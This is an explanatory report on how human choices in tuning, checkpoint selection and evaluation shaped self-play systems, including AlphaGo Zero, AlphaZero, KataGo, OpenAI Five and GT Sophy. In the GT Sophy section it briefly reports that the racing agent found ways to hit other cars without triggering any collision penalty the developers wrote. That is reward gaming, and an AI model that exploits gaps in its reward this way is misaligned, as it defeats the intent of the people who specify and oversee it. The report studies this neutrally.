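# Model selection, tuning and evaluation as indirect channels of human judgment

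## What is the outer loop, and where do people act in it?

Developers of a machine-learning system use model selection to decide which version to keep, and tuning to decide which settings to train it with. These steps shape every such system, including those that learn without any human examples. A well-known case is AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that plays the board game Go. It started from random moves and learned only by playing against itself (Silver and Hassabis, 2017, *AlphaGo Zero*). After three days it won 100 games to 0 against the earlier version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

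Nobody intervened while the Go program trained, but people had made many decisions beforehand. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues report in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* that they modelled the program's neural network on the best image-recognition systems of the day and chose the training settings to suit it. They also fixed the length of the run and wrote the rule for when a newly saved copy of the program would replace the previous one. None of these decisions put a human game into the training data, but each helped determine the final program.

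### Inner loop and outer loop

A neural network is a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. Training adjusts them automatically in a repeated cycle, the inner loop. The network produces a prediction or a move, and an algorithm measures the error or the reward and nudges each parameter in the direction that would have improved the result. In AlphaGo Zero's three-day run, the inner loop drew on 4.9 million games of self-play.

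The outer loop is the cycle around training in which a person or program tries a version of the model, scores it, keeps or discards it, and changes the design before the next attempt. Google's *A scientific approach to improving model performance*, part of a tuning guide for engineers, divides the cycle into four steps for a team to repeat: pick a goal for the next round of experiments, design and run them, learn from the results, and decide whether to adopt the change.

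Some researchers define the outer loop more broadly than others. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), a survey of one branch of reinforcement learning (learning from rewards), reserves the term for an algorithm that learns all or part of another learning algorithm. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), starts from a similar definition, with parameters in the inner loop and settings in the outer one, but also counts the manual choices developers make between phases of training. The broad sense suits the question of human influence better because it includes settings that people pick by hand, and a setting has the same effect on the finished system whether a person or a search program picked it.

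Those settings are hyperparameters, values that someone sets from outside and that training does not change. The usual example is the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the parameters. The architecture is the layout of the network, meaning its layers and how they connect. In Google's example, a network has three hidden layers of 10, 5 and 3 nodes. That layout is the architecture, and it becomes a model once the parameters have particular values.

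A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's parameters at one moment of training (Google Cloud, *Use checkpoints in Gemini model tuning*). AlphaGo Zero's training software saved one every 1,000 steps. Performance often does not rise steadily during training, so the last checkpoint is not always the best. *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning* (Wurman, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) describes the training of GT Sophy, an agent that races in a PlayStation driving game. Late in training, one checkpoint might be slightly better than the previous one at overtaking on a straight and slightly worse in a tight corner. A single run therefore produces many candidates, and someone has to choose which to use.

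When the training examples come from a fixed collection, developers usually divide it into parts. With 10,000 labelled photographs of birds, for example, they might train the program on 8,000 (the training data), use another 1,000 to compare versions and settings (the validation data), and keep the last 1,000 untouched until the end for an unbiased estimate of how well the chosen version works (the test data). The validation photographs never adjust a parameter, but they still influence the finished program because developers discard versions that do badly on them. The test data are necessary because, after enough comparisons, the chosen version may suit the 1,000 validation photographs better than it suits photographs of birds in general.

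A self-play program generates its own training data, so it has no fixed dataset to divide into training and validation sets. Matches between versions serve as validation instead. Playing strength is usually measured by Elo rating, which a formula computes from game results. The difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one will beat the other. On the scale that Silver and colleagues used, a player 200 points ahead has a 75% chance of winning.

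### Five points at which people act

*HARK Side of Deep Learning* (2019) jokingly calls the manual form of the outer loop "grad student descent", after gradient descent, the standard inner-loop algorithm. Several graduate students are assigned to find a good architecture or good settings, and they try things until something works. In this process, people can propose candidates, choose the score, choose the winner, decide when to stop, and change the design after watching the result.

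The outer loop starts with proposing configurations, because selection can only choose among those proposed. Google says there are too many possible configurations for any existing algorithm to search without human guidance, and that most automated searches cover a range of options that people set by hand. If the best result lies at the edge of that range, Google advises widening it and searching again. Finding a starting configuration also takes some manual trial and error.

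Programs have since taken over part of this work. *NeoResearch* (2026) describes an autonomous research system for time-series models, in which an inner loop trains and checks each design and sends incompatible ones back to an outer loop for revision. In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026), a single language-model agent searched for a better image-processing network under one strict design constraint, while the researchers recorded human interventions. Such a record is valuable because in most projects nobody could tell afterwards which ideas came from a person and which from a search.

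People usually choose the score before any tuning starts. Google's guide assumes that the team has already picked measures that represent, as well as possible, what it will care about once the system is in use. Every later comparison applies that choice, including the thousands that a search program may make overnight with no person present.

Developers sometimes then use a rule to pick the winner. In AlphaGo Zero's training, a new checkpoint replaced the current best if it won more than 55% of 400 games between them, a margin that reduced the chance of promoting a checkpoint that had won by luck. For GT Sophy, a committee did much of the picking, using a ranked spreadsheet, plots and videos. Even in simpler cases, people need judgment to interpret the scores. Training the same design twice from different random starting points can give noticeably different scores, so a small lead may be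 due to chance. Google also advises teams to adopt an improvement only if it outweighs the complexity it adds.

To stop training, people decide how long a run should last and which checkpoint to keep. Google's *Determine the number of steps for each training run* recommends giving all runs in a comparison the same maximum length, saving checkpoints often, and choosing the best one afterwards. The runs are far too long if the best checkpoint always falls in the first tenth, and longer runs might help if it keeps falling in the last quarter. GT Sophy was faster than 95% of the human players in its reference data within a day or two, but Wurman and colleagues let it train for at least nine more days, until its lap times stopped improving. If they had stopped once it matched a good human driver, the same inner loop would have produced a slower agent.

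People have the most freedom at the last point, when they change the design after seeing the result. Instead of only choosing among existing candidates, they can create a new one. GT Sophy lost its first team event against human drivers, in July 2021, by 86 points to 70. The developers then enlarged the network, adjusted the rewards and improved the mix of opponents in training, and the agent won the October rematch by 104 to 52. Outsiders easily overlook this kind of work. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) describes an engineer who notices that incoming data have shifted, adjusts how the data are prepared, retrains the model and re-tunes a few settings, all of which the company records as maintenance.

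*The Nonlinearity Coefficient* (2021) argues that people cannot withdraw from the outer loop altogether. An algorithm that tunes hyperparameters has hyperparameters of its own. Another algorithm could tune those, and so on, but at the top someone has to set something by hand. Research agents do not refute this argument, but they weaken what follows from it. The person at the top could provide a detailed design or just one sentence stating a goal, and a detailed design puts far more human judgment into the system.

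### Kinds of score and kinds of information

The scores that decide these choices differ in how they involve people. A formal score comes from rules alone. For example, a computer can calculate the win rate between two checkpoints of AlphaGo Zero from the rules of Go and the two programs, without reference to how humans play.

A human-referenced score measures a system against human performance or against a set of test items that people made. Wurman and colleagues compared GT Sophy's lap times on one track with the best laps of more than 17,700 players, and found that its average lap was about as fast as the best human lap. They reported this comparison as a result, but it would become a selection score if a team used it to decide whether to keep or drop a version.

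A human verdict is a person's judgment of how a system behaves. Before the races, test drivers drove against the last few candidate versions of GT Sophy, and their subjective reports counted in the final decision.

A selection can pass on information about the task, human skill and human preference. Information about the task concerns the problem itself, such as which Go moves win or how a tyre grips at speed, and most of it would hold if no human had ever attempted the problem. Information about human skill concerns how well people perform the task and in what manner. Information about human preference concerns what people want from the system or would object to. It is roughly true that the more a score involves people, the more information about them it gives the system, but this does not distinguish between the kinds of information.

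In Go, playing like a human expert can be very different from playing well. Silver and colleagues trained a network with the same architecture as AlphaGo Zero's to predict the moves of human experts. It predicted human moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but was a much weaker player. Anyone who had chosen between the two networks by how well they predicted professional moves would have kept the weaker player, and so passed on information about how people play at the expense of information about how to win.

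Information about human preferences can be separated just as clearly from information about human skill. At one stage the GT Sophy team tried to write penalties that assigned blame for collisions more accurately, and stewards (the referees of racing) and test drivers judged the resulting versions much too aggressive. Their judgment conveyed a good deal about what people will tolerate from another driver, but almost nothing about how fast people drive or how to take a corner. By contrast, a rule to release a racing agent as soon as it beats the human record conveys one fact about human skill, the record time, and nothing about manners. Choosing a learning rate by win rate between versions conveys neither skill nor preference, only information about which setting learns the game better.

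Whether a score is formal or comes from human judgment does not determine whether it carries information about the task or about people's preferences. An engineer who sees the training error shooting upwards and lowers the learning rate is making a human judgment, but only about the task and the training process. A collision count is a formal score because software can compute it by a fixed rule, but a team chooses to count collisions because people mind being hit. The preference enters once, when someone chooses the score, and the software applies the same rule from then on. Many real choices involve both kinds of information. The GT Sophy committee looked for versions that seemed both the most competitive and the best behaved, so it was judging racing and conduct together.

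These distinctions matter to researchers who want highly capable systems that hold little information about human beings. In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant give one reason to want such systems. If a system doesn't know what people approve of, a plan it makes that looks good to a human inspector is more likely to be good. Self-play and simulation remove the most obvious source of this knowledge but leave the outer loop in place, so it matters what information about people passes through the loop, and how much.

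The amount of information a choice conveys is measured in bits. One bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options, such as a fair coin toss. Picking one checkpoint from eight equally promising ones conveys three bits, because three yes-or-no answers are enough to identify it. If everybody could have predicted the pick, it conveys almost no information. The number of bits measures only the amount of information, not its subject. Three bits from win rates are about Go, while three bits from a panel of test drivers may be only about racing etiquette.

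## Which choices shaped AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, and what scores decided them?

AlphaGo Zero's developers settled several of its most important choices by win rate. They had two versions of the program play each other and kept the one that won more games. The neural network's design came from image recognition, where researchers rank designs by how accurately they label photographs. Other features came from earlier versions of AlphaGo, which had learned from human games.

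### The evaluator

While AlphaGo Zero trained, a software component called the evaluator applied the 55% rule to each new checkpoint over 400 games. Silver and colleagues report that the best network so far generated the self-play games that the program learned from, in batches of 25,000, so the evaluator was in effect selecting training data. When a checkpoint failed, training still continued from the newest parameters, but the older network kept generating the games.

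With a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, the three-day run of 700,000 steps produced about 700 candidates, and a later 40-day run with a larger network produced about 3,100. The threshold for replacing the current best checkpoint was strict. An equally strong checkpoint would pass by luck about 2% of the time, and one that would win 52% of games in the long run would pass only about 10% of the time. The developers used their own judgment to set this threshold on a formal score, accepting that small improvements would often have to wait in return for fewer false promotions.

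The software set its threshold for resigning hopeless games in a similar way. It played 10% of self-play games to the end without resigning, and adjusted the threshold so that fewer than 5% of resignations gave up a winnable game.

### Tuning the search

Before each move, AlphaGo Zero searches through possible continuations, 1,600 of them during training. At every position in the search it follows the move with the highest sum of two numbers. One is the average evaluation of that move so far. The other is a bonus for moves that the network thinks promising and the search has rarely visited:

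bonus = c × P × √(total visits to the position) ÷ (1 + visits to this move)

P is the probability the network assigns to the move, and c is an exploration constant. A large c spreads the search over many moves, while a small c concentrates it on those that looked best early on. Neither the rules of Go nor the inner loop determines c, so it has to be set in the outer loop.

Silver and colleagues used Gaussian process optimisation, an automated method, to look for the search settings that gave the strongest self-play with a network from a preliminary run. Before the 40-day run, they tuned the settings again with the network from the three-day run. They don't describe the procedure, but *Bayesian Optimization in AlphaGo* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2018) explains how DeepMind used the method on the earlier versions of AlphaGo.

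The team had first tried tuning one setting at a time, playing 1,000 games for every value. A game took about 20 minutes, so even with 400 graphics processors each value took 6.7 hours. Six settings with five values each would have taken 8.3 days. Bayesian optimisation is cheaper because it uses all the results so far to decide what to try next. It went as follows:

1. The team chose between three and ten settings to tune, and kept one version of AlphaGo fixed as the opponent.
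2. The tuning program proposed a combination of values, and AlphaGo played 50 games with it against the fixed version.
3. A statistical model called a Gaussian process took in the win rate and revised its predictions for every possible combination, including untried ones. Each prediction had a margin of uncertainty.
4. The program then proposed the combination with the highest expected improvement, and the cycle began again.
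5. At the end, typically within a few hundred trials, it recommended the combination with the highest predicted win rate.

Expected improvement is the average of max(f − f\*, 0), where f is the uncertain win rate of a new combination and f\* is the target to beat, usually the best result so far. Because a shortfall counts as zero, a combination whose predicted win rate is mediocre but very uncertain can still be worth trying. The method therefore explores unfamiliar values as well as refining good ones.

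Fifty games give only a rough estimate of a win rate. The standard error of a win rate p over N games is √(p(1 − p)/N), or about 7 percentage points for an even match when N is 50. Chen and colleagues gave the model this error along with each result, so that it could combine many noisy trials instead of relying on any one.

In two rounds of development before the 2016 match against Lee Sedol, tuning raised AlphaGo's win rate against its untuned self from 50% to 63.2% in one round and 64.4% in the other, gains of 94 and 103 Elo points. The tuned values were very different from those people had set by hand. Many settings also depended on one another, so nobody could have found the best combination by adjusting them one at a time.

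In the same paper, Chen and colleagues describe a higher figure, 66.5%, in two ways. In the abstract, it is the result of tuning the latest AlphaGo before the match. In the body, it is the win rate of a version with a tuned formula for dividing its thinking time over the game, against a version that spent 30 seconds on every move. The second description is more specific, so it is safer to attribute the 66.5% to time management and use the other two figures for the search settings.

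### What the earlier versions passed on

The tuning also changed the design of later programs. Early AlphaGo judged a position using a value network, which estimated who would win, and a rollout, which quickly played the game to the end with a simple move-picker. A setting called the mixing ratio determined how much each judgment counted. As development went on, the tuning program gave more and more weight to the value network, and according to Chen and colleagues this eventually led the team to abandon rollouts, which AlphaGo Zero does not use.

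The team made this discovery with versions that had first learned to predict the moves of human experts, and whose value networks had then learned from games the programs played against themselves. AlphaGo Zero never saw a human game, but its lack of rollouts goes back to these experiments on programs that had studied many. The experiments were scored by self-play win rate, which mainly reflected a fact about the task, that a good value network judges positions better than quick playouts do. But the team had measured this on networks with a human starting point, and it might not have held for a program that started from random moves. The published comparisons don't include an AlphaGo Zero with rollouts, so they don't show whether it did.

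After every round of tuning, the team also gave the developers of the next version what it had learned, including the values of the settings. AlphaGo Zero's preliminary run must have used some search settings before there was a network to tune them with. Silver and colleagues do not report where those settings came from, but taking them from an older AlphaGo would fit this practice. Later tuning could replace these values, but by then the preliminary network had already learned from games played with them.

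Automatic tuning still involved human judgment. The team tried to make the mixing ratio change over the course of a game, but the parameters of the formula they used were hard to tune together. Someone then inspected a plot of the win rates and noticed that all the good versions of the formula gave nearly the same ratio, 0.48, at about move 150. The team rewrote the formula around that move, which made the tuning much easier. The finding agreed with an observation that AlphaGo's self-play games were usually decided between moves 150 and 200.

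Some of the tuned settings also affected training directly. The team generated training games with fast versions of AlphaGo that took as little as a quarter of a second per move. Tuning strengthened four key versions of these fast players by 300, 285, 145 and 129 Elo points. Tuning in the outer loop therefore improved the games that the networks trained on in the inner loop.

### From image recognition to Go

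AlphaGo Zero's network is a residual network, a stack of blocks that each add their input back to their output. Each block therefore only has to learn a correction to its input, which makes very deep networks easier to train. Between the layers, a step called batch normalisation keeps the signals on a steady scale. The developers modelled the network and its training settings on image-recognition systems that used both techniques. This design suits the program's input, which represents the Go board as a 19-by-19 image.

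Image recognition also has an outer loop, spread over many laboratories. Researchers propose a network, train it on photographs that people have labelled, and build on it if it labels new photographs more accurately than its rivals. Residual networks became standard because they did well on this test. Human judgments about what is in a photograph therefore helped determine the layout of AlphaGo Zero's network, even though that network was trained only on games of Go.

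Very little of the content of those judgments can have reached AlphaGo Zero. Millions of labels helped to show that adding a block's input to its output is a good way to train deep networks, but nobody could work out from that what any photograph showed. The method proved useful in Go for reasons unrelated to human categories such as dogs or teapots.

Silver and colleagues tested how much AlphaGo Zero's network design improved its play at Go. They compared four designs, which used either residual blocks or the older AlphaGo's plain layers, and either one network for both choosing moves and judging positions or a separate network for each. They trained every design on the same 2 million self-play games, then tested each in a tournament using AlphaGo Zero's search, at five seconds per move. Residual blocks added over 600 Elo points (a 600-point lead corresponds to winning about 97% of games).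 Combining the two networks added about 600 more, partly because one network is faster to run, but mainly, in the developers' view, because doing both jobs made it learn a more general representation of the board.

These results show the value of the design, but not why the team first adopted it. The 2 million games came from an earlier run of AlphaGo Zero, so a version of the program existed before the comparison. AlphaGo Master, which started from human data and beat top professionals 60–0 online in January 2017, also used the design. It is unclear from the published account which program had it first.

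### Did human game records influence any choice?

Silver and colleagues used the GoKifu dataset of professional games to check how often AlphaGo Zero's preferred move matched the professional's. They plotted this accuracy throughout training and for all four designs in the architecture comparison. It reached 49.0% after the three-day run and 51.3% after the 40-day run. Developers could easily turn such a dataset into a human-referenced score by preferring versions that agree more often with professionals.

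Nothing in the documented decisions suggests that options were chosen for how well they predicted professionals' moves. The evaluator and the tuning program both used game results. In the architecture comparison, AlphaGo Zero kept the combined network because it made the program much stronger, even though separate networks predicted professionals' moves slightly more accurately.

This evidence covers only the choices that the developers explained. They do not say which graphs they consulted during the project, and a curve of agreement with professionals would be a natural place to look for signs of a software fault. They also give no reason for ending the shorter run after three days, when the program had already overtaken the version that beat Lee Sedol.

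Human players were involved in the evaluation in two other ways. The published Elo scale includes the results of AlphaGo's matches against Lee Sedol and Fan Hui, the European champion, because ratings based on self-play alone are unrealistically high. These results affected the program's reported strength but not the evaluator's 55% rule, which needed no such scale. Fan Hui was also a co-author, one of seven people who designed and built AlphaGo Zero's evaluation framework. The paper does not specify what he contributed, so readers cannot tell whether a professional's judgment affected anything beyond the final tests.

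### The developers' list of domain knowledge

To support the claim that AlphaGo Zero needed no human expertise, Silver and colleagues listed all the knowledge of Go it used. They counted anything someone would have to replace before the program could learn a different game of the same type. The list has four entries: the rules, a precise scoring method for finished games, the board's grid shape, and the fact that rotating or reflecting a position does not change its value.

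The AlphaGo Zero paper's list of domain knowledge covers facts about Go but leaves out what people had learned about training a program to play it. It omits the tuned search settings, the residual design, the image-recognition training settings and the absence of rollouts. Most of these omissions are reasonable by the developers' own definition, since a residual network is not a fact about Go. The search settings are a harder case because the team had tuned them for strength at Go, and in 2017 outsiders could not tell whether they would suit another game.

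### What AlphaZero changed

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) introduced AlphaZero, a more general program that learned chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go, with a separate training run for each. It had no evaluator, so the newest parameters always generated the next games, whether or not they had beaten the previous ones.

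AlphaZero also used the same search settings for all three games, except for the exploration noise, a random disturbance of the network's move probabilities that makes the search try unexpected moves. The noise parameter was 0.3 for chess, 0.15 for shogi and 0.03 for Go, in inverse proportion to the typical number of legal moves. Other settings were the same as AlphaGo Zero's unless the developers stated otherwise, so the constants tuned on Go were apparently used unchanged for chess and shogi.

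With the same search settings, AlphaZero also did well at chess and shogi. In matches of 100 games, it beat the chess program Stockfish with 28 wins and 72 draws, and the shogi program Elmo with 90 wins, 2 draws and 8 losses. This is good evidence that the settings held little information specific to Go, and it largely justifies leaving them off the earlier list. Nobody reported a version tuned for chess, so the results don't show whether these settings were the best for that game. The AlphaZero paper's own list of domain knowledge includes the scaling of the exploration noise and a limit on the length of chess and shogi games, which implies that a hyperparameter can contain knowledge of a game.

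Some training settings changed between AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero. AlphaZero ran 800 simulations per move instead of 1,600, learned from 4,096 positions at a time instead of 2,048, and began with a learning rate of 0.2 instead of 0.01. The developers do not report what tests led to these numbers. They do mention trying a simpler encoding of chess and shogi moves, which gave almost the same final result but slightly slower training.

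It is hard to tell how much the evaluator mattered. AlphaZero beat the three-day AlphaGo Zero by 60 games to 40, but the two differed in several respects. Tian, Ma and colleagues (2019) compared the methods more directly in *ELF OpenGo*, an open reconstruction of AlphaZero by researchers at Facebook. They trained a small network for 12 hours by each method, and the one trained by AlphaZero's method won 100 games to 0. They attribute this to AlphaZero's method spending less time waiting, which allows more training on the same hardware. A short test with small networks is weak evidence about whether an evaluator helps in a long training run where time is plentiful.

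### What replications and successors report

When Tian and colleagues replicated DeepMind's method, they found that the papers did not specify the exploration constant c or the size of the "virtual loss", a temporary penalty that stops parallel searches from all examining the same moves. They had to choose both themselves. They chose 1.5 for c based on preliminary experiments, and it did best of the three values they compared in a shortened training run. For the virtual loss, they chose 1 because it had a natural interpretation, then tested six alternatives against it. A value of 0.5 did almost equally well, winning 49% of games, while 0.1 won only 22%.

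The opponent in these tests was often an earlier prototype that had beaten four of the world's top 30 professionals by 20 games to 0. Tian and colleagues had used human players to establish the prototype's strength, then used it as a benchmark. The later scores were still game results, but they relied indirectly on those matches against people.

Researchers still had to choose a checkpoint without the evaluator. The strength of ELF OpenGo's networks varied considerably during training, even late in the run, so the researchers played them against each other and chose the network from step 1.29 million of 1.5 million as their final one.

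Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, reintroduced an evaluator for KataGo, a program that surpassed ELF OpenGo with about a fiftieth of the computation. A new network only had to win at least 100 of 200 games against the current one. An equally strong network would pass slightly more than half the time, and one with a long-run win rate of 45% would pass about 9% of the time. The rule therefore blocks clear setbacks but lets small improvements through quickly. KataGo used an exploration constant of 1.1 and ELF OpenGo used 1.5. Both programs became superhuman, so evidently no single value is correct.

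KataGo also shows how human ideas can enter through a formal score. Wu gave the network extra inputs that mark concepts Go players use, such as liberties (the empty points next to a group of stones) and ladders (a long capturing sequence). To measure how much each addition helped, Wu trained versions without it for about two days and rated all the versions in about 147,000 games. The full program reached 1,329 Elo points. Without the Go concepts and two small rule-based shortcuts, it reached 1,168 and needed about 1.55 times as much training to reach the same strength. A person who knew Go had proposed liberties and ladders, although the win rate used to test them involved no human concepts.

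Image recognition also contributed to KataGo. KataGo's network uses global pooling, which gives every part of the network a summary of the whole board, and Wu notes that a similar idea had already improved image classification. In published tests that held everything else in the program constant, removing global pooling lowered KataGo's rating by 176 Elo points, so this time games of Go were used to check an idea from work on labelled photographs.

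How carefully people have to tune a program like AlphaZero seems to depend on the context. Wang, Emmerich and colleagues (2020), in *Analysis of Hyper-Parameters for Small Games*, varied 12 settings of an AlphaZero-like program and found its training highly sensitive to them. This is compatible with AlphaZero's success in three games, because values that transfer from one game to another can still be rare, and somebody had to find them.

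*Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay* (Liu and Wang, 2026) gives a rare description of tuning by hand. Liu and Wang trained QZero for five months on seven graphics processors, without human games or search. Its network is AlphaGo Zero's with the normalisation layers removed, so QZero also uses a design that came from image recognition. The researchers adjusted the settings frequently for the first two months and left them alone for the last three. They had too little hardware to run experiments side by side, so they tried changes one after another, either starting again or continuing from the latest checkpoint. Some of their trial and error therefore took place within QZero's own training.

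Liu and Wang made their most important change after the first three attempts failed. Each time, the network's outputs collapsed to identical values and never recovered. They added an opening phase in which the network learned from the final results of games instead of from its own estimates, and the next three attempts all started successfully. The reason for this change was plain from the training process itself, but they do not say what score guided the many smaller adjustments. Automatic matches against past versions tracked the program's progress but did not decide which network would generate the next games.

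QZero does imitate human players in one respect. AlphaGo Zero received the same reward for every win, whatever the margin, and programs of that kind often stop fighting for points once the result is beyond doubt. Liu and Wang noted that a human player would go on competing for every point, and gave QZero a larger reward for winning by more. The reward is about 5.4 for a win by half a point and about 9 for a win by a hundred. Like the collision count in GT Sophy's case, this formula contains a human preference. Liu and Wang disliked how earlier programs played with a safe lead and changed the reward to discourage it.

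## What enters when people play against a system and inspect it between versions?

AlphaGo Zero's developers could make many choices by having programs play each other. The developers of two later systems, OpenAI Five and GT Sophy, regularly tested them against people and changed them between tests. OpenAI used these tests mainly to measure its program's strength. Sony, which built GT Sophy, also used its tests to decide how the agent should behave.

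### OpenAI Five's redesigns

The program OpenAI Five played Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five try to destroy each other's base. Each player controls one character, called a hero, and a game lasts about 45 minutes. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2021), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe how OpenAI trained the program by self-play from June 2018 to April 2019. It played 80% of its training games against its current version and 20% against older ones. On 13 April 2019 it beat OG, the reigning world champions, two games to none.

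The developers kept redesigning the program during those ten months. Restarting training after every change would have cost too much, so they developed a method they called surgery, in which they altered the network or the game and continued training with the existing parameters. For example, they connected new inputs to the network with weights of zero. The enlarged network then played exactly as before, and training could change the new weights if the inputs proved useful. The team performed more than twenty of these operations, and many other attempts failed.

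Berner and colleagues list the successful changes under fifteen dates and attribute none of them to a defeat or an opponent's comment. Three of the changes were updates to Dota 2 by its publisher, Valve. Many others gave the program more information about the game, such as the time until certain creatures would reappear, or let it use another item. The developers describe this as ordinary engineering, in which a team starts with a simple system and adds to it piece by piece.

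Human opponents influenced what the program had to be ready for, and when. People play the latest version of Dota 2, so the team had to adopt Valve's updates to compete with them. It moved to a new version eight days before the match against OG. Another redesign seems to have been preparation for The International, Dota 2's biggest tournament. In early August 2018, the program's matches used a special rule that gave a team several couriers, the units that carry items to heroes. On 18 August, four days before the program appeared at the tournament, the developers switched training to a single courier. They also removed some inputs that they labelled "cheating", a word they use elsewhere for seeing things that a human player could not. Removing those inputs imposed a human preference about what makes a contest fair but gave the program almost no information about how to play.

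### Automatic ratings and human matches

Between matches, the team relied on TrueSkill, a rating system similar to Elo in which a player with a lead of about 8.3 points wins roughly 80% of games. A separate group of computers constantly played the newest version against reference programs of known strength. Each rating took 750 games, and the team got a new one about every two hours.

The developers used this formal rating to decide whether to keep many of their changes. When they gave the program control of a new action, they first allowed it in a few training games and then gradually in more. If the rating fell, they undid the change and tried again more slowly. When they doubled the size of the network's memory layer, they had to fill the new connections with random numbers, and they chose the largest ones that did not noticeably lower the rating.

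The developers also made most of their hyperparameter changes in response to ratings. When the program's improvement plateaued, they tried new settings. They lacked the computing power to test these in separate experiments, so they tested them on the main run, keeping some and reversing others. They still had to decide that progress had stalled and guess which setting might help, but these judgments concerned the task and the training process, not how people play.

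The matches against people provided far fewer results. Berner and colleagues list 24 major games, four of which took place before the main training run began. Of the other 20, the program won 15. All five defeats came in August 2018, including both games at The International, and the program then won the remaining 12 games. An unbroken run of wins shows that a program is strong but not which of two recent versions is stronger, so by the end only the automatic ratings could compare them.

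In two documented cases, watching the program or worrying about its opponents did lead people to make a change. In the first, the developers noticed that the program's heroes tended to stay together in one of the three lanes connecting the bases and fight anyone who came along. They considered this a trap, because it brought quick rewards but gave up the resources in the other lanes. They therefore assigned each hero to certain lanes at random during training and penalised it for leaving them. They later compared training with and without the rule and found little difference. The finished program moved its heroes around the map much more often than human teams, which tend to keep heroes in their own areas.

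The second case was the learning rate. Shortly before The International, the developers thought the program was very good but probably not as good as the best human teams. In the last few days they repeatedly changed the learning rate by hand, hoping for a surprising improvement. After the two defeats, they concluded that human intuition, especially under time pressure, is a poor way to set hyperparameters. The human opponents motivated these changes but gave the developers no information about which learning rate to choose.

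Close inspection was more useful on another occasion, when a developer investigating a failed surgery found by accident that setting 128 of the network's learned parameters to zero made it win about 55% of games against the unaltered version. The developers believe that training had missed this improvement because it raised the win rate but not the rewards that training was maximising.

Human players also commented on the program's style, such as its early preference for large group fights and its willingness to attack with a badly wounded hero. Berner and colleagues use these comments to describe the program and do not report discarding a version because of them. Much more human knowledge entered outside selection, through the hand-written rewards and the scripts that bought items. During training, the developers varied the scripted purchases at random, partly by drawing on the items people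 usually buy. Those usual purchases were the only data from human games that the system used.

### What the Rerun experiment measures

After OpenAI Five beat OG, the team trained a second program, Rerun, from scratch with the final design. Rerun took two months and 150 petaflop/s-days of computation, whereas OpenAI Five had used 770 by the time it played OG. (A petaflop/s-day is a day of computing at a million billion operations per second.) Rerun won more than 98% of its games against the final version of OpenAI Five, and it was still improving when the team stopped it.

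The experiment appears at first to measure how much computation could be saved by everything the developers had learned in ten months. A team that knew the final design in advance could train a stronger program with a fifth of the computation. Discovering that design took even more computation than the figures suggest, because the 770 excludes small side experiments and everything before the last complete restart. Both figures also count only the adjustment of parameters, which made up about 30% of the cost of the training run.

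But Rerun differed from the original in several ways at once:

- It had better settings. The developers changed only four hyperparameters during the run, on a schedule based on what they had learned, while the original had gone through months of trial and error.
- It had a stable environment. Rerun spent its whole training on the version of Dota 2 in which the two programs met. The original had trained on that version for only its last 17 days. Berner and colleagues acknowledge that a program has an advantage in the version it trained on, so part of the 98% may reflect familiarity.
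- It had a fresh start. The original inherited parameters learned under older designs and stopped improving at a lower level than Rerun reached. Surgery also made it hard to remove anything, so the network still carried inputs that no longer had any use.

The team could have separated these explanations by training a new program on the final version of the game with the settings of June 2018, or by putting a program with the final settings through the same series of surgeries. It reports neither experiment. If the stable game and the fresh start helped at all, the better settings account for only part of the saving.

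Rerun also suggests that some of the original adjustments were unnecessary. One hyperparameter controls how far ahead the program considers rewards. The developers gradually raised it to 840 seconds in the original run, but Rerun overtook the original with a value of 360 seconds.

Another part of the final design worked only because of when the developers introduced it. Divine Rapier is a valuable item that drops when its owner dies, so the enemy can take it. It first appeared five months into the original program's training and caused no trouble. When Rerun had the item available from the start, its rating could spiral downward. With the item banned, the rating kept rising.

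Since Rerun inherited all the lessons together, it can't show how much of the benefit came from matches against people. The human contribution was probably small, judging by the changes whose origin is known. Most of what Rerun inherited was information about Dota 2 and about how to train a network to play it.

### Too aggressive to race

People's judgments had a much more direct effect on GT Sophy. Just over a week before its first event against top players in July 2021, its developers tested the latest versions against some of the best drivers at Polyphony Digital, the studio that makes Gran Turismo. The agents pushed opponents out of the way and blocked them too aggressively when they tried to pass. According to Sony AI's *Don't Cross That Line! How Our AI Agent Learned Sportsmanship* (2022), the feedback was that such agents would be thrown out of the event for poor sportsmanship.

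In earlier tests against the studio's drivers, the agent had shown the opposite fault. The developers were penalising it for every collision, and it sometimes braked for no good reason or gave way when a rival came near. They later tried to penalise only the collisions it caused, but under every rule they wrote, it found ways to hit other cars without a penalty. They also considered training a program to assign blame from labelled examples of collisions, but had too few. The opinions of drivers and stewards therefore reached the agent mainly through repeated redesign.

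In the week that remained, the team changed the settings, trained a new batch of agents and used tests to pick the best. The main change combined a small penalty for any collision with larger penalties for the worst kinds. Wurman and colleagues report that an agent took 7 to 12 days to learn to race in traffic, so there was time for roughly one batch. After that, the team could improve the result only by choosing well among the versions they had.

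At the event, GT Sophy's four cars received two collision penalties and a warning, and the four human drivers received one penalty. The drivers' verdict had evidently changed how the agents behaved. The team introduced the new penalties and chose among the new agents in the same week, so it is impossible to tell how much each contributed to the improvement.

### How the team picked a version

For the second event, in October 2021, Wurman and colleagues describe the whole selection procedure:

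1. The training software saved checkpoints at regular intervals, which produced thousands of candidates.
2. Each candidate drove a race against other AI agents. An automatic filter compared lap times, collisions and departures from the track, and dropped any candidate that another one equalled or beat on every measure.
3. The remaining candidates raced a common set of opponents and took tests of particular skills, such as starting a race or using the slipstream (the area of reduced air resistance behind another car).
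4. The committee reviewed the results and chose a small group, judging both racing and conduct.
5. Every pair in this group raced each other several times under the event's own points system. The committee used the points and the collision figures to choose the finalists.
6. Test drivers at Polyphony Digital raced against the finalists and gave their opinions.

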